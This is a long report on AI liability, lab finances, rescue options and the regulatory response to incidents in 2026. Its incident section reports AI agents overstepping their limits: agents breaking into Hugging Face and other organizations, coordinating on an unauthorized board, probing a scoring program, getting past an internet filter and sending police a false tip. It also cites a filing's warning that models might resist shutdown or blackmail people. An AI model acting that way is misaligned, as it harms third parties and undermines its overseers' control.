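Suppose a lab's model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, and it makes this mistake in three places. An army medic using a military version gives a soldier too much of a drug. A private hospital that subscribes to the commercial version gives a patient the same overdose. A farm uses the commercial version to mix a pesticide, and the spray drifts onto a neighbor's land and kills her.

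*Feres* prevents the soldier's family from suing the government, although they receive military death benefits. They can sue the lab and any contractor that built the model into the medic's equipment. The lab would try the contractor defense, but it would probably fail the first element if the Army had only asked for a medical assistant and accepted the lab's existing model. If the Army had specified that doses must be correct, the lab would have failed to meet the specification.

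The lab might do better by blaming the Army's use of the model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's contracts with the Defense Department rule out "high-stakes automated decisions". Such restrictions annoyed the Pentagon in February, but if the medic's equipment gave the drug automatically under a contract like this, the lab could argue in court that the Army had ignored a clear limit.

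If the lab lost, it normally couldn't make the government share the cost. The Supreme Court ruled in *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977) that a supplier cannot recover from the government what it pays an injured service member. The lab could recover under a Public Law 85-804 indemnity, but only if it had negotiated one.

The lab would have a further defense if the soldier died in combat. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives of some victims sued the government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis air-defense system, and a federal appeals court dismissed the whole case in 1992. It reasoned that Congress had not meant courts to second-guess the use of force in combat. Courts have since disagreed about how far that reasoning protects a contractor from liability for its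 own mistakes.

The patient's family can sue the hospital and its doctors for malpractice and the AI lab for supplying a defective product. The lab can't use the government contractor defense, because no official specified the design. It would argue that a competent doctor should have noticed the wrong dose. A jury might divide the blame among the defendants.

The hospital's contract with the lab may limit how much the hospital can recover, but that limit generally doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. Some states cap part of the damages that patients can win from doctors and hospitals. Those caps usually don't cover the makers of medical products, so the family's lawyers might focus on the lab.

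If the patient had been a veteran in a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital, the family could sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act. *Feres* usually doesn't apply to treatment after someone has left the military. The family could also sue the lab.

The neighbor's family can sue the farm and the lab. Since *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York case, American courts have allowed people to sue a negligent manufacturer even if they have no contract with it. The lab cannot use its terms of service against the neighbor, who never agreed to them. It could argue that the farm used a general-purpose chatbot for dangerous work against the lab's advice. The family would need to show that the error was the lab's fault, or at least that the product was defective, and that the error or defect caused the death.

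Most victims of a large AI disaster would probably be bystanders, and a frontier lab has the least legal protection against their claims. At an illustrative $2 million per death, claims for 10,000 deaths would total $20 billion.

### What courts have decided so far

The early rulings involve much smaller harms. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide proceed with most of her claims against Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and product liability can apply even when a company was not careless. She also let claims continue against Google, which the mother accused of helping to build the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

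OpenAI won a case in Georgia the same month. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money, and Walters sued for defamation. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the journalist had not believed the claim. Such a warning works well when only the user is likely to be misled, but it would do little for the neighbor, who never saw it.

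Labs also can't count on Section 230, the law that protects websites from most liability for what other people post. A model writes its own answers, so a court may well hold the lab responsible for them.

California has now started a case closer to a disaster. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast. The suit seeks to hold OpenAI liable for cyberattacks that its agents carried out, Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. The case is likely to turn largely on how far a company is responsible for actions it did not instruct its software to take. If the state wins, victims of later accidents could use the same reasoning. If OpenAI wins because the attacks were unforeseeable, that defense would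 be weaker in a later case, since every lab now knows that agents can do this.

A lab could also face criminal prosecution. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that Florida prosecutors were investigating whether ChatGPT had helped a student accused of killing two people at Florida State University. Indemnification and liability caps generally apply to civil claims, so they would not stop a state from prosecuting.

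### The fight over who should be liable

Illinois came closest to considering the kind of liability shield a lab would want after a disaster. Senate Bill 3444 would have protected developers from liability for very large harms, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified by publishing detailed safety plans, as long as it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, but Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

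Oddly, under this threshold a merely careless lab could have owed damages after an accident that injured 99 people but nothing after one that injured 100. There is an argument for protecting companies only from losses large enough to destroy them, and the Price-Anderson Act partly does so, but it requires the industry to fund compensation before the cap applies. SB 3444, as CBS News described it, would have required companies only to publish plans and to avoid causing the harm intentionally or recklessly.

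The bill doesn't appear to have become law. The Illinois legislature instead passed Senate Bill 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) says the governor signed it on 6 July. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and have independent auditors check them every year.

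SB 315 adds little to a lab's financial risk. According to Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, only the state's attorney general can enforce its penalties of up to $3 million, and lawmakers amended the bill to say it creates no new way for private citizens to sue. They also delayed its start from 2027 to 2028. At its July rate, Anthropic would earn $3 million in less than half an hour. But the amendment doesn't take away victims' existing right to sue for negligence or a defective product, and the audits could give them evidence.

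U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower shield in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from civil suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. Developers would have to publish information about how their models work and would lose the protection if they were reckless. In the example above, the bill would help the lab against a suit by the patient's family but not one by the neighbor's family, since the farm was not giving the neighbor professional advice.

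Other members of Congress want to make suing easier. In September 2025, senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has released another draft with a similar aim.

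Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on government penalties instead. It would require labs to report safety incidents and would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general and participating states could enforce (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The maximum daily penalty is about 0.6% of Anthropic's daily revenue at the July rate, so the company could afford a single violation but not many violations lasting for months. Penalties of this kind punish a lab but don't compensate the people it harmed.

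A draft from Senate negotiators could change liability more than any of these. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, could expand liability, but the overall effect would depend on who could enforce the duty and whether the override covered ordinary state lawsuits as well as state AI statutes.

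Federal law stops states from setting their own safety requirements for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this also blocks most lawsuits over the design of a device that federal regulators have fully reviewed and approved. If Congress required approval for frontier models and used similar wording, a lab with an approved model might gain broad protection from lawsuits even if the law never mentioned immunity. Labs that dislike giving the federal government power to block their models might accept it in exchange for that protection.

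Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says divided government leaves the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Congress could also wait until after a disaster to limit liability, as it did for the airlines eleven days after the September 11 attacks. A lab that depended on this would be asking for help when the victims were already in the news, and other labs might lobby against it, as happened to OpenAI in Illinois.

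## Private owners, investors and commercial customers

Congress could take years to decide who should pay for an AI disaster. The lab's customers, insurers, investors, employees and suppliers could react within days or weeks, without the government's permission. The lab might therefore run out of money before officials decide whether to save it. How long it could last depends on its cash and existing spending commitments.

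### What the two labs earn and owe

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026, so its figures come from company filings. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press reports, some based on what it told investors. The annual rate in the table is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
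| Latest annual rate | About $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Main source of revenue | Businesses, which pay mostly by use | Businesses, with consumers second |
| Operating loss, July to September | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | About $901 billion | About $750 billion by the end of the decade |

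Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss in the third. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs more than long-term supply, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* attributes most of that to changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules, although no cash left the company.

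OpenAI's numbers are less certain. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the lower figure for its quarterly loss. The Financial Times gave the higher one, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), the company reported an annual revenue rate in October that was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier. The rate had not risen by the end of November and was nearly 20% below the company's projection, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

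Both labs have promised to buy far more computing power than they can pay for from current sales. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* reports that about $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of 30 September. Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud deals and must pay for some of them "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

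### What Anthropic told investors about disasters

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic warned that AI systems could take harmful actions on their own and at scale. It said models might "resist shutdown", blackmail people to stay in operation or break into other companies' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said new models could arrive too quickly for it to test and safeguard them properly. In the November amendment, it said it might "imminently" reach the point at which, under its safety policy, AI counts as dramatically speeding up progress.

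Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier lab, not only its own, could turn the public against the whole industry and lead to "sweeping regulatory responses". A lab that took precautions could therefore lose sales because a competitor was careless.

Anthropic said that people might sue it for harm its models caused and that its insurance might not be enough. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also warned that slower growth could strain its cash and make a default on its financing more likely, because its revenue depends on use while many of its costs are fixed. After a disaster, lawsuits could increase its costs just as customers left.

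Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investors who might later claim they were not warned, so the length of Anthropic's list is poor evidence of how likely it thinks a disaster is. Victims' lawyers could also cite the warnings in court to show that the company had foreseen the kind of harm their clients suffered.

### How quickly private parties could act

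Customers could act first, because those who pay by use can stop spending without canceling a contract. Anthropic would be especially exposed if its largest customers left. Five of them supplied more than $8 billion, or 25% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. About 250 customers each spent over $10 million in the year to September.

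Customers already switch labs quickly. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a blog post relaying the Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's share of business spending on the two labs at about 20% in January and nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 launched in September. By early December it had fallen to the mid-30s. The data came from OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many companies' models in one place, so its users can switch more easily than most. A bank that has built Claude into its software might need weeks to replace it, though it could turn the feature off the same day.

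Customers have not left after smaller failures. OpenAI's revenue grew by around 50% in the quarter when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's grew by 47% in the quarter when it disclosed breaches by its own models. But those incidents harmed few customers. After a disaster, a hospital or power company would have to explain to its regulators and insurers why it was still using the model.

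Insurers usually act more slowly, because commercial policies tend to run for a year and insurers often add exclusions only at renewal. They can act faster if the policy lets them cancel. After the September 11 attacks, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they were withdrawing cover for war and terrorism.

A lab would have little AI insurance to lose. In October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. At the illustrative $2 million per death used earlier, that would cover about 150 deaths. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for claims instead.

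The greater danger to a lab from insurers comes through its customers. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that insurers are already drafting broad exclusions for AI. If a hospital's malpractice insurer refused to cover decisions made with a chatbot, the hospital would probably stop using chatbots from every lab, even labs with clean records.

Even without a disaster, investors can change their minds within hours, though this does not always take money from the company. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. By November, after a briefing on its finances and a 6.4% one-day fall in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The stock fell 13% on its first day of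 trading, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close, but The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) notes that this was still well above the $83 offer price.

A fall in share price hurts a company most when it needs to raise more money, since it does not have to return what it has already raised. This makes OpenAI more vulnerable than Anthropic. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). In early December it was still trying to close its latest funding round, after cutting the round by $10 billion, according to Freedom Bunker. If a disaster happened during such a round, the new investors could decline to sign.

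Lenders could also refuse new loans immediately, but they usually can't demand early repayment of existing ones unless the borrower breaks the terms. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Some funds already can't buy bonds with that rating, and a further downgrade would make borrowing more expensive.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't force the founders to change course. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust of outsiders with no financial stake chooses most of the board. The company must also weigh the public benefit and the people it affects alongside its shareholders' returns. Its directors could therefore keep a dangerous model off the market even if investors objected. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised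 to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He has not yet had to keep that promise through a long loss of revenue.

Employees can leave almost as quickly. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him. The board reinstated him within days. California, the labs' home state, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

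Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September, so a rival could hire many of the most important ones. Its listing made thousands of current and former employees rich on paper. Some staff could afford to resign on principle after a disaster, and others might leave if their shares fell sharply.

The last group is suppliers, which an AI company would still have to pay after its sales stopped. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power by December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That business also makes the Grok models, which compete with Claude. If Anthropic fell behind on its payments, SpaceX might gain customers by cutting off Anthropic's access.

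A cloud company can cut off a customer within a day or so if it decides that the customer has broken its rules. Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before shutting off its servers in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. But Parler was a minor customer, whereas Anthropic has agreed to spend about $121 billion with Google. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic alongside the share offering. Companies that both supply the lab and own shares in it would lose sales and their investment if it failed, so they would probably renegotiate before demanding money it did not have.

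### An illustrative stress test

If the government or Anthropic itself stopped all of the company's sales for 18 days, as long as the halt of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic would lose $3.2 billion in revenue at its July rate of $65 billion a year. A stop of 32 months, as long as the space shuttle's after Challenger, would cost it $173 billion. At the newer rate of $81 billion a year, the losses would be $4.0 billion and $216 billion. OpenAI, at $50 billion a year, would lose $2.5 billion and $133 billion from the same two stops. These illustrative figures assume that revenue would otherwise have stayed flat.

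Anthropic could easily survive the shorter stop. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and the share offering and private placement brought in about $105 billion more. The total is roughly $237 billion, minus whatever it has spent since.

The longer stop would probably exhaust that money. This estimate assumes, for simplicity, that the stop began on 1 October 2026 with the new money already in the bank, and that suppliers insisted on full payment. Anthropic would owe $70.7 billion in the first year. If the rest of its commitments to the end of 2030 were spread evenly, it would then owe about $9.8 billion a month, and the money would run out after about 29 months. Paying $20 billion for 10,000 deaths would shorten that to about 27 months.

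The calculation leaves out salaries, interest and other costs, which would shorten the time. But the commitments may be smaller in the early years, and suppliers might accept less. Anthropic could probably last through a stop as long as Apollo's twenty months if its creditors were patient, but it would struggle to last through one as long as the shuttle's.

OpenAI would run into trouble sooner because it already depends on new investment. It forecasts that it will burn $40 billion in cash in 2027, assuming its revenue triples to $105 billion. Without any sales, it would need $145 billion that year, less whatever it could save by cutting costs.

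Neither lab could expect its old customers to return after 32 months. The shuttle was still useful when it flew again, but an AI model would be obsolete after that long. If a lab had also stopped training new models, its competitors would be several generations ahead.

NASA could bear the longer stop because its money came from Congress, not from flights. Its budget rose from about $7.8 billion in 1986 to about $9.1 billion in 1988, although the shuttle didn't fly again until the last days of that budget year. NASA had no bonds to repay and no investors who could sell. Congress could have cut its funding, but that would have required a public decision to abandon the program, whereas a lab's customers can leave one at a time without any such decision.

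### Rescue and public ownership

A lab that could not raise private money might turn to the government. The proposals so far would protect very different things.

| Proposal | The technology | The company | Its shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal guarantee for loans | Yes, by helping to finance data centers | Partly, through cheaper borrowing | Indirectly; lenders come first |
| No bailout | Only if other labs continue | No | No |
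| 5% government stake | Little effect | Perhaps, through political support | They give up 5% unless the government pays |
| 50% public stake | Perhaps, if the public owners want it to continue | More likely than with 5% | They lose half their holding unless the government pays |
| Nationalization | Yes, if the government funds the work | Not as an independent business | Only through compensation |

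The dispute over guarantees began on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's chips. Under such a guarantee, the government would repay the lenders if OpenAI could not. Friar withdrew the suggestion within hours. The next day David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier labs and that others would replace any that failed. Altman agreed that a company that made bad decisions should fail, and said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers.

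The dispute was about ordinary business losses, so it doesn't settle what either man would say after a disaster. Sacks's reason would still apply as long as the other labs were healthy, but not if every lab lost its customers at once.

Altman has also reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in OpenAI, which would be worth about $62 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation the company was seeking in its latest funding round. If OpenAI gave the shares away, it would receive no cash for an emergency. The government would gain from OpenAI's success but would have no duty to rescue it, since shareholders normally risk only the value of their shares. A stake might still make officials more reluctant to impose a penalty that would destroy the company, which is a good reason to worry about a regulator owning part of a business it regulates.

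Trump has welcomed such stakes. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of which Congress had already provided as grants. He wrote afterwards that he would make similar deals "all day long". He argued that taxpayers should share the profits, but did not promise that the government would absorb the losses if a company caused a disaster.

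Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake, which would give the government a much larger interest in a lab's survival but might not give the public control. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the government could own half the ordinary stock and still be outvoted unless Congress also changed the company's structure. Owners who lost shares without payment would probably sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property.

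Full nationalization would come closest to giving a lab a sponsor like NASA. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would take over the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle it safely. He thought this might look more like the Pentagon's relationship with its big contractors than an outright seizure. Either way, government funding would let the work continue through a long stop.

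Shareholders would do much worse if nationalization followed a disaster. Compensation normally depends on what the property is worth when the government takes it, and by then the share price might have collapsed. Congress would also need to decide whether the government took on the victims' claims or left them with the old company.

### Are the labs too large to fail?

Anthropic and OpenAI have together promised to spend about $1.65 trillion, though over different periods. Suppliers are building data centers in reliance on those promises. If a lab collapsed, its suppliers could lose a customer and an investment, and the damage could spread to their lenders and to ordinary people's pension funds. The US government similarly rescued the insurer AIG in 2008 because its failure would have hurt banks around the world. AIG survived, but the government took almost 80% of the company and shareholders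 lost most of their money.

The comparison with AIG is weaker than it looks. Most of the labs' commitments are for computing power that suppliers have not yet delivered, and a supplier could rent the same chips to another lab. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could absorb large losses. Smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda, from which Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $86 billion of chips, would find that harder. If their failure threatened the financial system, the government could help their lenders without saving Anthropic.

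A lab's most valuable assets are easy to move. A trained model is a set of files that a buyer with enough suitable chips could run within days. A buyer can also hire the staff, as Microsoft did in March 2024 when it hired most of the employees of Inflection, a smaller AI lab, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. A bankruptcy court can approve a sale quickly too. General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, and on 10 July a new company backed by government money took over its main business, leaving the old shareholders with nothing.

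A buyer might not want the model that caused the disaster, but it would probably want the company's researchers, chips and customers. In a bankruptcy sale, it could often avoid taking on most of the existing legal claims against the company. Work on the technology would then continue, while the victims competed with other creditors for the proceeds of the sale.

Such a sale would need a financially healthy buyer. Regulators might object if one of the few remaining labs bought another, and would almost certainly block a Chinese buyer. If the disaster had frightened customers away from every lab, no American buyer might have enough money, and the spare chips would lose much of their value. A rescue would be most likely then, and officials would have good reason to use public money to protect the data centers and researchers before the shareholders.

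## Who decided what after the AI incidents of 2026

Several AI systems did harm in 2026, though no lab needed a rescue. The response shows which officials act when no single agency sponsors the technology, and how well they work together. It is only a small test, because nobody reported any deaths.

### The incidents

The most serious incident began on 11 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. Over three days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

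METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the attack in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

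Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

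The known harm was mostly to computer security and to the people who had to investigate and repair the damage. In another case, an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### What Washington did

No federal agency took charge of the Hugging Face case the way NASA did after the Apollo fire, when it set up a review board within a day. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, gave the fullest public accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

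The White House preferred the private talks that led to its unpublished rules. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August that lawmakers were attacking this "ad-hoc" strategy. Tucker also reported that the companies were offering ideas that would let them keep their federal contracts. By September the president had settled on voluntary commitments, in the White House Accord.

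The Commerce Department has a center for testing AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it lacked the funding and stable management to lead. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and Anthropic earns that much in a little over an hour. In April the department hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute is now its acting director.

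The center also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think the closer connection might bring the center more money. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

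An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. The Republican leader, John Thune, was among the senators negotiating the draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). In the House, a Democrat and a Republican had proposed letting the homeland security secretary order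 AI products slowed, suspended or shut down. By early December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

These efforts often conflicted. In July the FTC proposed a policy that would weaken state AI laws, and by September it was investigating the companies those laws were meant to restrain. The Commerce Department shut down two Anthropic models in June over a jailbreak with no reported victims, but no federal agency appears to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything after hundreds of its agents attacked another company.

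So the severity of the response did not match the harm. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, compares the June episode to a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along. A lab would find it hard to plan for a disaster when the rules are improvised, because what happened to it might depend on which official acted first.

### Authorities a president does not command

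A friendly president could restrain the federal departments but not the states or the European Union. The table shows the main state and EU laws on frontier models as of early December 2026.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
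| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a safety plan; have outside auditors check it | $3 million | Takes effect in 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Assess and reduce major risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | Commission could enforce it from August 2026 |

The state laws rely on disclosure and fines that a large lab could easily pay. California's law also defines a serious incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior. So it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

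States have stronger tools in their ordinary laws. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, and after a disaster other states could bring similar cases without passing new laws.

### The attempt to override the states

The Trump administration has tried for a year to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on such laws, voting 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Trump's order that December created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

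Political pressure has achieved more than the legal theory. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the new version had lost important testing requirements.

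Pressure against state AI laws has not always worked. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the industry asked him to veto it. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to bring the bill back. He and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a House draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws.

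States passed 131 AI laws in 2025, by the trade group CCIA's count, and some conflict, which gives companies a practical reason to complain. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, as saying that companies want consistent national rules and that preemption is not a goal for its own sake. His example was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it.

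The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would preempt some state laws but give a lab only limited protection after a disaster. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding requirements for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It preserved generally applicable laws, which would normally include negligence and consumer protection. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making it a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

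A proposal by Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, would protect labs much more. The Commerce Department's testing center would decide which models met the industry's best safety practices, which is a lot to ask of the center in its present state. Labs would not be liable under state law for the relevant type of risk from those models.

### What Europe can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate a frontier model and demand that its maker reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its October rate of $81 billion a year for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion, roughly 800 times the Illinois penalty.

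Anthropic could afford even that fine, so the threat of losing European customers may matter more. The American government could object, and perhaps threaten tariffs, but it has no vote in the decision. The Commission could not shut down a model in the United States, so a lab that left Europe could keep working at home.

Europeans will also find it easier to sue. New EU liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They expressly treat software as a product, and someone injured by a defect does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Europe will have both strict liability and a regulator, whereas David Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of an approval system (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

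### The labs' own pauses

The labs themselves ordered most of the halts. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a broader pause on training, testing and any use of outside tools for its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that the chatbot episode triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to the probing of government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after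 internal safety tests* (2026).

Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed the main training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) says the company wants better protection for the model's weights (the files that contain what it has learned) and better alignment (the model behaving as its makers intend). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of employees have already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are moving now.

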